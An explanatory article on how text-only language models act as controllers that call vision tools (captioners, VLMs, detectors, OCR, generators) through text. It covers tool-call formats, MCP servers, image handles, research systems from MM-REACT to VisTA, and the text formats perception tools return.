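# How text-only language models use vision tools: reading and making images through text

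## Text-only models and the vision systems they call

A text-only language model takes in and produces only text. It can still answer questions about photographs, and request new ones, if software connects it to other models that handle images and return text. In this arrangement, the text-only model is the controller, which plans, calls the other models and writes the answer. The models and programs it calls are its vision tools. The plain text that passes between the controller and its tools is the text interface, and all the controller's information about an image comes through it.

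### Tokens and pixels

A language model works on tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each of them an entry in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, writes a text as a sequence t₁, …, tₙ of entries from that finite list. A model of the usual kind gives the sequence the probability

p(t₁, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) · p(t₂ | t₁) · … · p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

and generates text by choosing a next token, adding it to the context (the text that the model has to go on so far) and repeating the step.

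An image is a different sort of object. It is a grid of pixels, H high and W wide, with C numbers at each point, normally three, for red, green and blue. The vocabulary has no entries for these numbers. A determined user could turn the picture file into characters with base64, an encoding that programs use to send files as text, and paste in the result. A photograph of three megabytes then becomes about four million characters, enough to overflow even a context of a million tokens. The characters also spell out a compressed file, in which no readable stretch corresponds to a face or a street sign. (Drawings in the SVG format are an exception, because an SVG file is itself readable code.)

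### What the other models take in and give back

Imagine a photograph of a market stall, with two people behind the counter and a hand-lettered price sign.

A captioner takes an image and returns a sentence or two, such as "two people selling fruit at an outdoor market". It doesn't accept questions, so a detail such as the price of the fruit appears in the caption only if the captioner happens to include it.

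A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text and produces text, so a user can ask it what the mangoes in a photo cost. Vo describes three parts: a visual encoder that turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a language model, and a mechanism that lets the language model use those vectors. A describer is a VLM that turns images into text for a controller.

An object detector returns a list of labels, here "person" twice and perhaps "banana" several times, each with the coordinates of a box around the object and usually a confidence score. It does not write a description of the scene.

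A text reader performs optical character recognition (OCR), which converts the writing in an image into characters, often with their positions. Newer readers convert whole documents and can be small. IBM's Granite Docling V2 comes in versions of 500 million and 2 billion parameters, and the smaller one processes 18.49 pages a second on a single graphics processor, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* news page.

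A segmenter marks which pixels belong to an object. Its output, called a mask, is a grid as large as the image, and a text-only model can't use it directly, just as it can't use the image. Another program has to reduce the mask to words or numbers, such as the share of the image that the object covers.

An image generator works in the opposite direction, from a text prompt to a picture. Most current generators use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a numerical encoding of the prompt. The controller can write the prompt, and it typically gets back a file name.

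### Tool calls

Suppose a user asks the controller what the mangoes cost in `stall.jpg`. The software that runs the model placed a list of tools in the model's context before the conversation began, with each tool's name, description and expected arguments. Instead of answering, the model generates a short structured request, usually in JSON, a plain-text format for names and values. The request names a tool, the file, and a question such as "What price is on the sign?" The software recognises the request, opens the file and sends the image to a VLM. When the reply arrives ("Mangoes, 3 for $5"), the software adds it to the context as ordinary tokens, and the model continues generating from there.

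The controller only ever handled the image's file name. A file name, path or identifier that stands for an image is called an image handle.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is an open standard for how applications discover and call tools that separate programs offer. A developer who packages a vision tool as an MCP server can use it from any application that follows the protocol, whichever language model the application runs.

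Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM language models (Chinese media call it Zhipu), offers its coding subscribers a server of this kind. Its eight tools include one for extracting text from screenshots, one for reading charts, one for comparing two pictures of an interface, and a general one for tasks the others don't fit. In most applications, pasting a picture into the conversation bypasses the server, because the application sends the picture straight to the language model. Z.ai therefore advises users to save the image in a local folder and mention it by name, which serves as the handle.

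### Models that take images directly

A natively multimodal model doesn't need a text description of the image. In the common design that Vo explains, the software cuts the image into square patches, for example of 16 × 16 pixels, so an image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196 patches. With three colour values per pixel, each patch contains 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector. An encoder refines each vector using the others, and the language model then processes them alongside the vectors for the text. Unlike text tokens, which come from a finite vocabulary, visual vectors can take any value in their space, so a shade of green or the tilt of a sign can reach the language model without being put into words.

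This route also loses detail. *Vision*, a guide that the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote for an experimental model in August 2026, explains that the service scales down larger images before the model processes them, and that a "low" detail setting shrinks them to 512 × 512. DeepSeek's announcement of the model gives a limit of 384 tokens per image, so even a dense page of print has to fit within that limit.

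The terms overlap somewhat. A natively multimodal model that answers in text is also a VLM under Vo's definition, and the same model can serve as a describer for a controller that takes no images. The two arrangements differ in whether the model that works out the answer also receives the image.

### Which models lacked image input in late 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic added image input to their leading models in 2023 and 2024. Some of the strongest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, still lacked it well into 2026.

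Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is the clearest example of a text-only model. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's input and output as text. It also reports that GLM-5.2 ranked first among open models, and third among all models then available, on the Intelligence Index, a composite of tests that the firm Artificial Analysis maintains. Evidently, a model did not need image input to rank near the top of that index.

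Its successor, GLM-5.3, was also text-only. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the two models share a base and that every gain came from post-training, the stage after initial training on a large body of data. *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (2026), a Chinese news report from 快科技, states that the flagship GLM-5.3 had no multimodal support. Z.ai's *Model Overview* presents GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, as the first natively multimodal one in the GLM-5 series. For a time, a subscriber who wanted to use Z.ai's strongest model with screenshots had reason to combine the two, with GLM-5.3 as the controller and the Flash model describing images behind the MCP server.

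Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November 2026. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reports that the model adds visual understanding. On 2 December, Mistral, a French AI company that also hosts other makers' models, began offering it for work that starts from interface screenshots and architecture diagrams. People who run models on their own hardware had to wait for the weights, which Z.ai had not published on release day and planned to release after "safety hardening" (Willison, *GLM-5.4*, 2026).

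DeepSeek made the same change a little earlier. Its chatbot gained image recognition first, and CnTechPost's *DeepSeek rolls out image recognition feature ahead of V4.1 update* (2026) dates the launch for all users to May. On 21 August, DeepSeek added an experimental vision version of V4-Flash to its programming interface (API). On 10 September, DeepSeek (2026) replaced both that version and the text-only V4-Flash with V4.1-Flash, which takes images natively. Four days later, it began sending all requests for V4-Pro, its previous flagship, to the new model as well. API requests for any of these older models therefore now go to a model that accepts images. The older open weights remain in circulation, and anyone who still runs V4-Flash from them has a text-only model.

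DeepSeek's figures give a rough idea of how much vision matters for such a user. In the model card for the experimental version, DeepSeek compared it with an ordinary V4-Flash that ignored the images in its tasks. On ApexBench, a test of agents on multimodal work, the version with vision scored 36.5 and the text-only model 26.2. On Agents' Last Exam, the scores were 27.3 and 25.2. The much smaller gap on the second test suggests that some tasks that include images depend on them very little. Other differences between the models may also have affected the scores. The text-only model had no descriptions of the images, and one that could call a vision system for them might well do better.

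### Why people still use the text route

The most obvious reason to use a text-only model is that strong ones are available, but this reason is getting weaker. DeepSeek published the weights of V4.1-Flash along with the model. Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, has a vision encoder, and Gölge (2026), in *Machine Learns*, reports that it matches GLM-5.3 on a coding-agent index while using 47 percent fewer tokens per task. The text-only model is no cheaper either, at least for hosted use, since Mistral charges the same for GLM-5.4 as for GLM-5.3.

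Regardless of which models currently lead, keeping vision separate lets a system's owner replace the model that describes images without changing the text-only model that calls it. Z.ai did roughly this when it brought GLM-5.3-Flash to its vision server, and subscribers only had to install a newer version of the server. Building vision into a model takes more work. Z.ai trained the Flash model on a new multimodal corpus of 30 trillion tokens, whereas it went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 without a new base model. With separate parts, the owner can also add a specialist, such as a document reader, for the kind of image that matters most in a given job.

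Small devices are another reason, though the evidence is thinner. A phone may have room for a modest language model and a narrow vision tool but not for a large model that does everything. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the organisation's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, from a model that fits on the phone. The example shows that a useful vision tool can be very small, but it doesn't involve a language model calling that tool.

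Because everything passes through the text interface, a person can later read the controller's queries about the image, the replies and the steps it took next. A natively multimodal model leaves no such record of what it extracted from the image, only vectors that few people could interpret. The text preserves the describer's output, but a reader needs the original image to check whether that output was right.

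In its *Model Overview*, Z.ai argues that vision has to be part of the model itself, so that the model can decide when to look and use what it sees to choose its next step. Its reason is that much coding work produces something people look at, such as a web page or a game, and many faults appear only when the program runs on a screen. It adds that users should not have to translate their working environment into text. The argument is plausible, but a text-only model can also decide when to look, by calling a vision tool, though it has to know what to ask about an image it has never received. Z.ai also reports that GLM-5.3-Flash scores 63.4 on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, against 46.2 for GLM-5.2. These scores do not settle the question, because the two models differ in architecture and training data as well as in image input, and the comparison does not test a text-only model with a good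 image-description tool.

### From 2022 to 2026

In 2022 and early 2023, most capable language models took only text, so researchers connected them to separate vision models to handle images. MM-REACT, HuggingGPT and ViperGPT all appeared in March 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4's image input to the public that autumn, Google and Anthropic released models with the same ability over the following months, and open VLMs came much closer to proprietary ones during 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model without image input, and other makers of open models also kept prioritizing text. This again gave researchers a reason to pair a capable text-only model with a vision model that describes images for it. By June 2026, the leading open model was GLM-5.2, which was text-only. DeepSeek moved its API to a natively multimodal model in September, and Z.ai's flagship gained image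 input in November.

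## How the controller selects, calls and chains vision tools

To answer a question about an image, the controller picks a vision tool, gives it the image's file name, reads the reply and decides what to do next. The controller needs good vision tools, but it also has to choose the right one, copy the file name correctly and use the reply sensibly. Early systems often failed at these steps.

### One call, step by step

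Suppose a user photographs a café receipt, saves it as `r.jpg` and asks whether it adds up. The software that runs the controller, known as the client or the harness, has already collected descriptions of the tools. Under the Model Context Protocol, it sends each server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a definition of every tool it offers. For a simple text reader, the definition could look like this, where the input schema specifies the arguments:

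```json
{
  "name": "read_text",
  "description": "Returns the printed text in an image, line by line.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "image_path": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["image_path"]
  }
}
```

The client puts the tool definitions into the controller's context, where they take up tokens even if the controller never uses the tools. The July edition of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), explains that a server makes caching easier by always listing its tools in the same order, because a model provider can reuse stored computation when the start of the context hasn't changed.

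When the user's question arrives, the controller has to settle whether to call a tool, which one, and with what arguments. Here it generates a short request:

```json
{ "name": "read_text", "arguments": { "image_path": "r.jpg" } }
```

The client forwards the controller's call to the server as a `tools/call` message, and the server runs a text-recognition model on the file. Once the result is in its context, the controller either answers or makes another call. The handle `r.jpg` only has to reach the tool unchanged.

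### A receipt from start to finish

Say the text reader returns this:

```
CORNER CAFE
2 FLAT WHITE @ 3.80     7.60
BAGEL                   4.25
SOUP                    6.50
LOYALTY DISCOUNT       -1.00
TOTAL                  17.35
```

The controller still has to pick out the amounts, add them and compare the sum with the printed total. The table lists each step of the whole job and a likely failure at that step.

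| Step | What happens | How it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a tool | The controller requests `read_text` | It answers without calling anything, or calls a captioner, which returns "a receipt on a table" |
| Fill in the arguments | It copies `r.jpg` | It writes `receipt.jpg` instead |
| Run the tool | The server opens the file and reads it | The server times out or has no access to the folder |
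| Return the text | Six lines enter the context | A digit is wrong, or the last line is missing |
| Extract the amounts | 7.60, 4.25, 6.50 and −1.00, with a total of 17.35 | The controller includes the unit price of 3.80 or skips the discount |
| Add them | A calculator returns 17.35 | The controller adds without the calculator and makes a slip |
| Compare | The sums match, so the answer is yes | The controller blames the café for an error that arose in an earlier step |

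Some of these failures are easy to notice. If `receipt.jpg` doesn't exist, the tool returns an error message, and the controller can list the files in the folder and try again. If the name belongs to a different receipt, the controller gets that receipt's text and no warning. Extraction errors also produce no warning. The sum is 21.15 if the controller includes the unit price, and 18.35 if it leaves out the discount. In either case, the controller would tell the user that the café had made a mistake.

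For this question, the controller can check its work by comparing the sum with the total. A misread digit will usually make them differ, so a match is fairly good evidence that the earlier steps went well. A mismatch could come from any of those steps, so the controller should read the receipt again before it reports an error. Most questions about images offer no such check. For example, if a tool returns the wrong colour for the café's awning, nothing else in the reply will reveal the mistake.

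Long chains are also fragile because errors accumulate. If the steps succeed independently with probabilities p₁, …, pₖ, and the controller never recovers from an error, the whole chain succeeds with probability p₁ · p₂ · … · pₖ. Seven steps that each work 97 percent of the time give a correct result about 81 percent of the time. Designers can make the steps more reliable, use fewer of them, or let the controller try to detect failures and recover. The systems of 2022 and 2023 combined these approaches in different ways.

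### Thought, action, observation

*MM-REACT* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) took a loop from ReAct, an earlier method for language models that call text tools such as search engines, and applied it to images. ChatGPT, then text-only, first generated a "thought" about what information it lacked, then an "action request" for a vision tool. The tool's output was added to ChatGPT's context as an "observation", and ChatGPT then generated its next thought.

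ChatGPT had no built-in format for tool calls, so the prompt told it to begin any request for a vision tool with the word "Assistant," and to include the file path. The software searched the model's output for that word with a regular expression (a pattern for matching text), extracted the tool's name and the path, and ran the tool. The prompt also described each tool's abilities, input and output, and gave a few sample dialogues. The prompt and the conversation had to fit together in a context of 4,096 tokens, which limited the number of tools.

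The advantage of the loop is that each request can depend on everything the tools have returned so far. If q is the question, aₜ the controller's request at step t and oₜ the text that comes back, then

aₜ = π(q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

where π stands for the controller. If the text reader returns nothing for `r.jpg`, that fact becomes part of the input to the next request, and the controller can ask a captioner whether the picture shows a receipt at all.

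In one MM-REACT demonstration, a larger version of the receipt problem, a user uploads several receipts and the system works out the total cost of a trip. In another, Yang and colleagues replaced ChatGPT with a language-only GPT-4, and the system correctly answered a physics question it had previously got wrong. They reported no accuracy figures because they had no suitable annotated benchmark, so these single cases show that the loop could work but not how often it did.

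### Keeping track of the images

A system that edits images creates new ones as it works, and a controller that can't see them may easily lose track of which is which. In *Visual ChatGPT*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem in more detail than anyone else at the time. They connected a text-only OpenAI model to 22 vision tools, many of which create or alter pictures. In one example, a user uploads a photo of a yellow flower and asks for a red flower with the same depth structure, drawn as a cartoon. The controller calls a depth estimator, then a generator that follows the depth map, then a style editor, and each call produces a new file.

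The software gave every upload a random, unique file name. It then inserted an invented exchange into the conversation, in which the user states the name and the assistant confirms that the image has arrived. Each image made by a tool got a four-part name: an identifier for the new image, the operation, the identifier of the input image, and the name of the original. For example, `ui3c_edge-of_o0ec_nji9dcgf.png` is an edge drawing made from image `o0ec`, which derives from the original `nji9dcgf`. The controller can therefore read an image's history from its file name.

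Wu and colleagues also removed parts of their prompt to see what would go wrong:

- Without a tool's name, the model guessed at names until it hit an existing tool or an error.
- Without an account of when to use each tool, it sent a style change to the tool that replaces objects.
- Without the input and output formats, it passed the wrong arguments.
- Without unique file names, a later reference could lead to the wrong picture.

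Examples of tool use mattered less, and the model could often manage without them. The model also sometimes invented file names and tended to answer from the conversation when it should have called a tool. To counter this, the software ended every user message with a reminder that a text model must use tools to observe images and a question about whether it needed to use one now.

These tests are illustrations too, with no failure rates. Still, the details that proved necessary in 2023 closely resemble the fields of today's tool definitions: a name, a description and an input schema. The reminders matter less now that developers train models to call tools. In *What is Codemode*, Ronacher (2026) attributes a model's readiness to call a tool to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour.

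### Planning first, then running the tools

In *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023), the controller plans the whole job before any tool runs. The system uses models from Hugging Face, a website that hosts a very large number of them, and works in four stages.

1. **Planning.** The controller turns the request into a list of tasks in JSON. Each entry has a task type, a number, its arguments and the numbers of any tasks it depends on.
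2. **Model selection.** For each task, the software finds models of the right type, ranks them by downloads and offers the most popular to the controller, which picks one.
3. **Execution.** The software runs the chosen models, with independent tasks in parallel.
4. **Response.** The controller receives the plan, the choice of models and the results, and writes an answer.

HuggingGPT extended the image handle to images that don't exist yet. Suppose a user wants a picture of a girl reading a book, in the same pose as the person in a photo. Task 0 detects the pose, and task 1 generates the picture from the pose and a text prompt. The controller can't name the pose file when it writes the plan, because no tool has made it yet. It writes a placeholder containing the number of the earlier task, and the software later swaps in the actual file.

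A prompt can hold descriptions of a few dozen tools but not of every model on Hugging Face. In the model-selection stage, the software therefore shows the controller only a short list of candidates, ranked by downloads, for the type of task it has already named. Shen and colleagues acknowledged that downloads are a crude guide to quality, since they also reflect a model's popularity.

HuggingGPT's evaluation suggests where such chains failed. Human judges assessed 130 requests with GPT-3.5 as the controller. The system could execute 91 percent of the plans, but the judges found only 78 percent of them reasonable. For model selection, the figures were 94 and 84 percent. The system resolved 63 percent of the requests. If the judgements of plans and model choices were independent, both would be reasonable about 66 percent of the time, so most of the failures could have arisen before any vision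 model ran. The success rate also depended on the controller's ability, falling to 16 percent with Vicuna-13b, a small open model.

Complex requests were harder still. Shen and colleagues had experts write plans for 46 of them. GPT-4's plans matched the experts' on 41 percent of the requests that needed a sequence of tasks and 58 percent of those with a branching structure, while GPT-3.5's matched on 18 and 21 percent. The comparison was lenient because it checked only the task types, not their arguments. But it accepted only one plan per request, so any other good plan counted as an error.

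Planning in advance saves time when tasks can run in parallel, but the controller must set the plan before it has any information about the image. If the plan calls for pose detection and the photo shows an empty chair, the detector finds no pose, and HuggingGPT's four stages include no step for revising the plan.

### Writing a program

The controller can plan more compactly by writing a program. In *Visual Programming*, Gupta and Kembhavi (2022) built a system named VisProg that did this with GPT-3. They gave GPT-3 a few instructions paired with hand-written programs, then a new instruction. GPT-3 wrote a program in the same style without receiving the image. Each line called one of 20 modules and stored the result in a variable that later lines could use. An interpreter ran the lines in order.

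One question given to VisProg is whether a small truck is to the left or the right of some people in helmets. VisProg's program finds the people, crops the area on one side of them and asks a visual question-answering model whether that crop contains a small truck, which is an easier question than the original. On GQA, a benchmark of multi-step questions about images, VisProg's accuracy was 2.7 points higher than that of the same question-answering model used alone.

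Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, replaced VisProg's small language with ordinary Python. OpenAI's Codex, a language model for code, received the specification of a set of vision functions, without the code behind them, and a question. One of the questions was how many muffins each child in a photo can have if they share fairly. Slightly simplified, the program is:

```python
def answer(image):
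    scene = ImagePatch(image)
    muffins = scene.find("muffin")
    children = scene.find("kid")
    return len(muffins) // len(children)
```

The function `find` runs an object detector and returns a list of image regions. In one photo, it found eight muffins and two children, and Python's whole-number division operator, `//`, gave four muffins per child.

The program has several advantages over a series of separate calls. Python does the arithmetic, so the controller can't miscalculate. A loop can repeat the same question for any number of objects. To find an alcohol-free drink, for example, ViperGPT locates every drink in the picture, asks a VLM what each one is, and asks a language model whether that drink contains alcohol. The program can also pass cropped regions and masks between functions as variables, without turning them into text. Because each intermediate result has a name, a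 person can check whether the detector found eight muffins. VisProg produced a web page with the input and output of every step, which helped users see why a program had failed and reword their instructions.

On two benchmarks, ViperGPT scored higher than one of its own tools did alone. On GQA, it reached 48.1 percent, against 44.7 for BLIP-2, the VLM it used for simple questions. On RefCOCO, which tests whether a system can find the object that a phrase describes, it reached 72.0 percent, against 55.0 for GLIP, its object detector. Systems trained on GQA scored much higher on that benchmark, up to 72.1 percent, but ViperGPT had no training on the task.

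What a program loses is clear from the notation that Surís and colleagues use. For a question q and an image x,

z = π(q) and r = φ(x, z)

where z is the program, φ executes it and r is the result. The image doesn't appear in the first equation, so the program can't depend on what the image contains. If the detector finds no children, the muffin program tries to divide by zero and crashes. If it misses one of the eight muffins, the program divides seven by two and returns three, with no sign that anything is wrong. The controller could have added a fallback, such as a search for "person" when "kid" finds nothing, but only if it had anticipated the problem. In MM-REACT's loop, the empty result would come back as an observation, and the controller could change its approach then.

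### The same designs with a newer model

*VIPACT* (Zhang, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) reran MM-REACT, ViperGPT and VisProg with GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the originals had used. The tests were Blink, a collection of visual tasks that people solve at a glance, and MMVP, which uses pairs of images that a common image encoder tends to confuse. The paper compared the three systems with GPT-4o given the images directly, and with its own system, VipAct. VipAct's central model, the orchestrator, calls VLMs to describe and compare images, and calls specialist models such as detectors and depth estimators. The table gives accuracy in percent.

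| System | Counting | Depth | Spatial relations | Localization | MMVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-REACT | 30.00 | 0.81 | 63.64 | 0.00 | 6.67 |
| ViperGPT | 29.17 | 0.00 | 48.95 | 18.85 | 53.0 |
| VisProg | 3.33 | 0.00 | 31.47 | 14.75 | 39.0 |
| GPT-4o with the image | 50.83 | 64.52 | 79.92 | 56.00 | 68.0 |
| VipAct | 70.00 | 90.80 | 86.70 | 63.11 | 70.7 |
| VipAct, orchestrator given only file paths | 59.71 | 69.35 | 83.22 | 60.66 | 54.0 |

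The zeros for depth mean that the systems usually produced no valid answer. The task asks which of two marked points is closer to the camera, so random guessing would score about 50 percent. Blink marks the points with red circles drawn on the photo, and none of the older systems had a tool that could find them, so a stronger controller did not help. The generated programs failed to run and contained no instructions for that case.

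The comparison probably understates what the older systems can do. Zhang and colleagues classed all three as unable to handle several images at once, so they left out the systems' scores on Blink's six other tasks, yet MM-REACT's own demonstrations include adding up several receipts. Zhang and colleagues also designed VipAct for this kind of test and gave it a tool for finding circles and other marks. Zhang, Rossi and colleagues repeat these figures in the version of *VipAct* that the AAAI conference published in 2026, but the figures are still results for a 2024 model.

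The table's last row is the most relevant to text-only controllers because VipAct's orchestrator received file paths instead of the input images, though its tools could still open the files. Accuracy fell on every task. Zhang and colleagues observed that the orchestrator made more general plans, gave its describers less precise instructions on what to focus on, and had trouble reconciling conflicting tool outputs. The path-only version still scored higher than GPT-4o with direct access to the images on six of Blink's ten tasks, including all four in the table. On MMVP it scored much lower than GPT-4o, at 54.0 against 68.0.

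The older systems' poor results seem to have come at least as much from their narrow tools and lack of error handling as from a controller that couldn't see. However, several of VipAct's tools return processed pictures along with text, and the test withheld only the input images, so the orchestrator may still have received some visual information.

### A vision server in 2026

By 2026, developers no longer had to invent a watchword or write a parser to connect a text-only model to vision tools. Z.ai's vision server provides eight ready-made tools, most of them for images that programmers work with.

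| Tool | Use |
|---|---|
| `ui_to_artifact` | Turns a screenshot of an interface into code, a prompt, a specification or a description |
| `extract_text_from_screenshot` | Reads code, terminal output, documents and other text |
| `diagnose_error_screenshot` | Analyses a picture of an error and suggests a fix |
| `understand_technical_diagram` | Interprets flowcharts, system architectures and similar diagrams |
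| `analyze_data_visualization` | Reads charts and dashboards |
| `ui_diff_check` | Compares two screenshots of an interface and reports differences |
| `image_analysis` | Handles images that don't suit the other tools |
| `video_analysis` | Describes scenes and events in videos of up to 8 megabytes |

ViperGPT's functions returned basic measurements, which the program combined. Several of Z.ai's tools do a complete job in one call, which shortens the chain but leaves more of the reasoning to the model behind the tool. For example, when `diagnose_error_screenshot` returns a proposed fix, the controller receives another model's conclusion.

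The descriptive names should make selection fairly easy, though some requests could fit more than one tool. A photographed receipt contains text but is not a screenshot, so the controller might reasonably choose either the text reader or `image_analysis`. If it chooses `image_analysis`, it has to ask for every line and amount, or it may get a summary that is no use for checking a sum.

The server needs a path to a file that it can open, which is why users of most clients have to save an image instead of pasting it. (Claude Code is an exception.) With a pasted image, the controller never gets a handle that it could pass to a tool. (What a text-only model may then say about the picture is a problem in itself.)

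Alibaba Cloud makes a similar distinction between models. Its help page *Add visual understanding capabilities* (March 2026) tells subscribers to pass images directly to models such as qwen3.5-plus and kimi-k2.5, but to add a "skill" for text-only ones such as glm-5 and MiniMax-M2.5. A skill is a set of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent can load when a task needs it.

### Why a shell command can't show an image to a model

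Coding agents do much of their work through a shell, the program that runs typed commands. Even a multimodal model can't view `r.jpg` by running `cat`, the standard command for printing a file's contents. Ronacher, who works on the coding agent Pi, explains that a shell command returns text, so the model gets characters instead of an image, as it does with base64. For the model to process the file as an image, the harness has to put the image data in the part of the request that the model's interface reserves for images. An ordinary command can't access that request, so the harness must provide a special tool for viewing images.

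A text-only model can't use a viewing tool, but it can still use the shell for vision by running a command that has the image analysed. The *Z.AI Vision Skill*, listed on a site for agent skills, includes a Python script that does this. The controller runs the script with an image path, a mode such as text extraction and an optional question. The script sends the image elsewhere for analysis and prints the result as text.

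The same distinction matters for tool servers. A Model Context Protocol result may contain text, images or both. If a tool returns an annotated image to a text-only controller, the client has to save the image and give the controller a handle to it. Otherwise the controller can't use the image.

Ronacher also points out that the harness and the shell often run in separate environments with different file systems. The shell may be inside a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits the damage a faulty command can do. A handle is only valid where the file exists. If the controller downloads `r.jpg` inside the sandbox and gives that path to a vision server outside it, the server may not find the file, even though the controller copied the name correctly.

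### Programs inside the loop

Coding agents have revived the use of programs that call tools, in a less rigid form than ViperGPT's. In Pi's Codemode, the model can write JavaScript that calls the harness's tools, runs several calls at once and passes results between them without putting everything into the context. According to Ronacher, agents now commonly inspect five to ten items from a tool's response and then write a script to process the rest.

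Looking at a few results before writing a program works well for images. Given 200 receipts, a controller could read five and find that some contain discounts and others list unit prices. It could then write a program that handles both and returns only the receipts whose totals don't add up. The remaining receipts may still differ from the first five in ways the program doesn't handle.

Codemode also lets the agent call image generators, which Pi doesn't offer as regular tools because their definitions would take up context. In Ronacher's example, a model writes a few lines of code to request a picture of a puppy, and the harness sends the picture back to the model and saves a copy on disk. A text-only controller could make the same request but would have to work with the saved file's path.

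### Learning which tool to choose

All these systems choose tools mainly by their descriptions, which may not reveal how well a tool works. *Learning to Select Visual Tools from Experience* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, CVPR 2026) instead trains a model to learn from results which tools to choose. Its system, VisTA, has 23 tools, including several that do the same job with different accuracy. The selecting model sees only each tool's number and general type. It picks a set of tools, and a second model, which stays unchanged during training, uses their outputs to answer the question.

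The reward for a selection of tools is 1 point if the final answer is right and 0 if the second model fails both with and without the tools. The selection loses half a point if the tools turn a right answer into a wrong one. For each question, the system tries several selections and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A right answer earns the full point even when the second model didn't need the tools, so the reward doesn't discourage unnecessary calls.

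On ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, the second model scored 76.4 percent without tools. The score was 76.1 percent when an untrained copy of the selecting model chose the tools and 73.0 when GPT-4o chose them, so poorly chosen tools can evidently lower accuracy. The trained selector raised the score to 79.1 percent, or 79.9 when it could revise its choice over up to three rounds. The gain was larger on altered charts, such as those with the text labels removed, where the score rose from 62.3 to 75.8 percent. A selector that found a single helpful tool whenever one existed would have reached 88.0 percent on ChartQA.

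Both of VisTA's models receive the image, so these results don't carry over directly to a text-only controller, which has to choose tools based only on the question and any descriptions it has obtained. VisTA also learns only which tools to call, not how to write their arguments, such as the coordinates of the area a zoom tool should enlarge.

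## What perception tools return as text

A vision tool may return a sentence, a single digit, a page of transcribed text or a long list of coordinates. The format affects which questions the language model can answer without another call and how much work it takes to answer them.

### One scene in six formats

Suppose a user photographs a bike-hire point on a university campus. A kiosk with a touchscreen is on the right, 3.6 metres from the camera. A bollard stands almost straight ahead at 4.6 metres, and three parked bikes are on the left, about 12 metres away. A bench is just visible farther off. The photo is 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high.

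A captioner might return one sentence of prose:

```
A bike-hire kiosk stands beside a path, with several bicycles in the background.
```

This caption is question-blind, meaning the captioner wrote it without knowing what anyone would ask. "Several" could mean three bikes or seven, and the caption omits the bollard.

If the controller instead queries a VLM for the number of bikes, the VLM returns a short answer, `3`, without evidence for the count. The controller has to call the VLM again for the next question.

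A text reader returns the writing:

```
CAMPUS BIKES
£2 per 30 min
Unlock a bike
Return a bike
Help
```

An object detector's list gives the left, top, right and bottom edges of each box, here in pixels:

```json
[
  {"label": "kiosk",   "box": [2842, 1417, 3342, 2750], "score": 0.83},
  {"label": "bollard", "box": [1780, 1826, 1908, 2478], "score": 0.71},
  {"label": "bike",    "box": [200, 1625, 500, 1875],   "score": 0.58},
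  {"label": "bike",    "box": [560, 1625, 860, 1875],   "score": 0.55},
  {"label": "bike",    "box": [920, 1625, 1220, 1875],  "score": 0.37},
  {"label": "bench",   "box": [2040, 1631, 2320, 1781], "score": 0.31}
]
```

A screen parser lists the parts of an interface. It normally works on screenshots, so here the software would first crop the photo to the touchscreen. The coordinates below run from 0 to 500 across the crop.

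```
text    [40, 30, 460, 80]    "£2 per 30 min"
button  [40, 120, 460, 210]  "Unlock a bike"
button  [40, 240, 460, 330]  "Return a bike"
button  [40, 400, 200, 460]  "Help"
```

The last format is a serialized scene. A fixed program takes the detector's boxes, adds distance measurements and writes out the result:

```
Counts: kiosk=1, bollard=1, bike=3 (1 uncertain), bench=1 (1 uncertain)
Nearest object: kiosk (next nearest: bollard)
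Kiosk: under 5 m, on the right
Bollard: under 5 m (borderline), in the centre
Nearest bike: 5 to 15 m, on the left
Bench: over 15 m, in the centre (uncertain)
```

| Format | The controller can answer | It can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prose caption | What kind of place is this? | How many bikes are there? What does hire cost? |
| Short answer | The question it just asked | Anything else |
| Transcribed text | What does hire cost? | Which of these words are buttons? |
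| Boxes with scores | How many bikes are there? Is the kiosk to the right of the bollard? | How many metres away is the bollard? What colour is it? |
| Screen elements | Where should someone tap to unlock a bike? | What is around the kiosk? |
| Serialized scene | What is nearest, and roughly how far away is it? | What does hire cost? Is anyone on the bench? |

A tool can combine several formats in one reply. *Mirage* (Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues, 2026) presents a 22-megabyte vision model from Cactus Compute that returns a description, boxes, transcribed text and relations between objects as a single JSON record. The record for a sample photo of a French stop sign gives the sign a score of 0.644 and its pole 0.558, and it puts the wrong accent on ARRÊT.

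### Positions and relations

Box coordinates come in several scales. The detector's list above uses pixels, whereas Cactus Compute's model uses a scale of 0 to 1,000 along each side of the image. On that scale, the bollard's box becomes `[445, 609, 477, 826]`. A controller that read those numbers as pixels would place the bollard far to the left, above the bikes. *GroundingPI* (2026), which presents a model for locating objects, uses a scale of 0 to 999. A tool's definition should therefore state its scale, or the software should convert all coordinates to a single scale.

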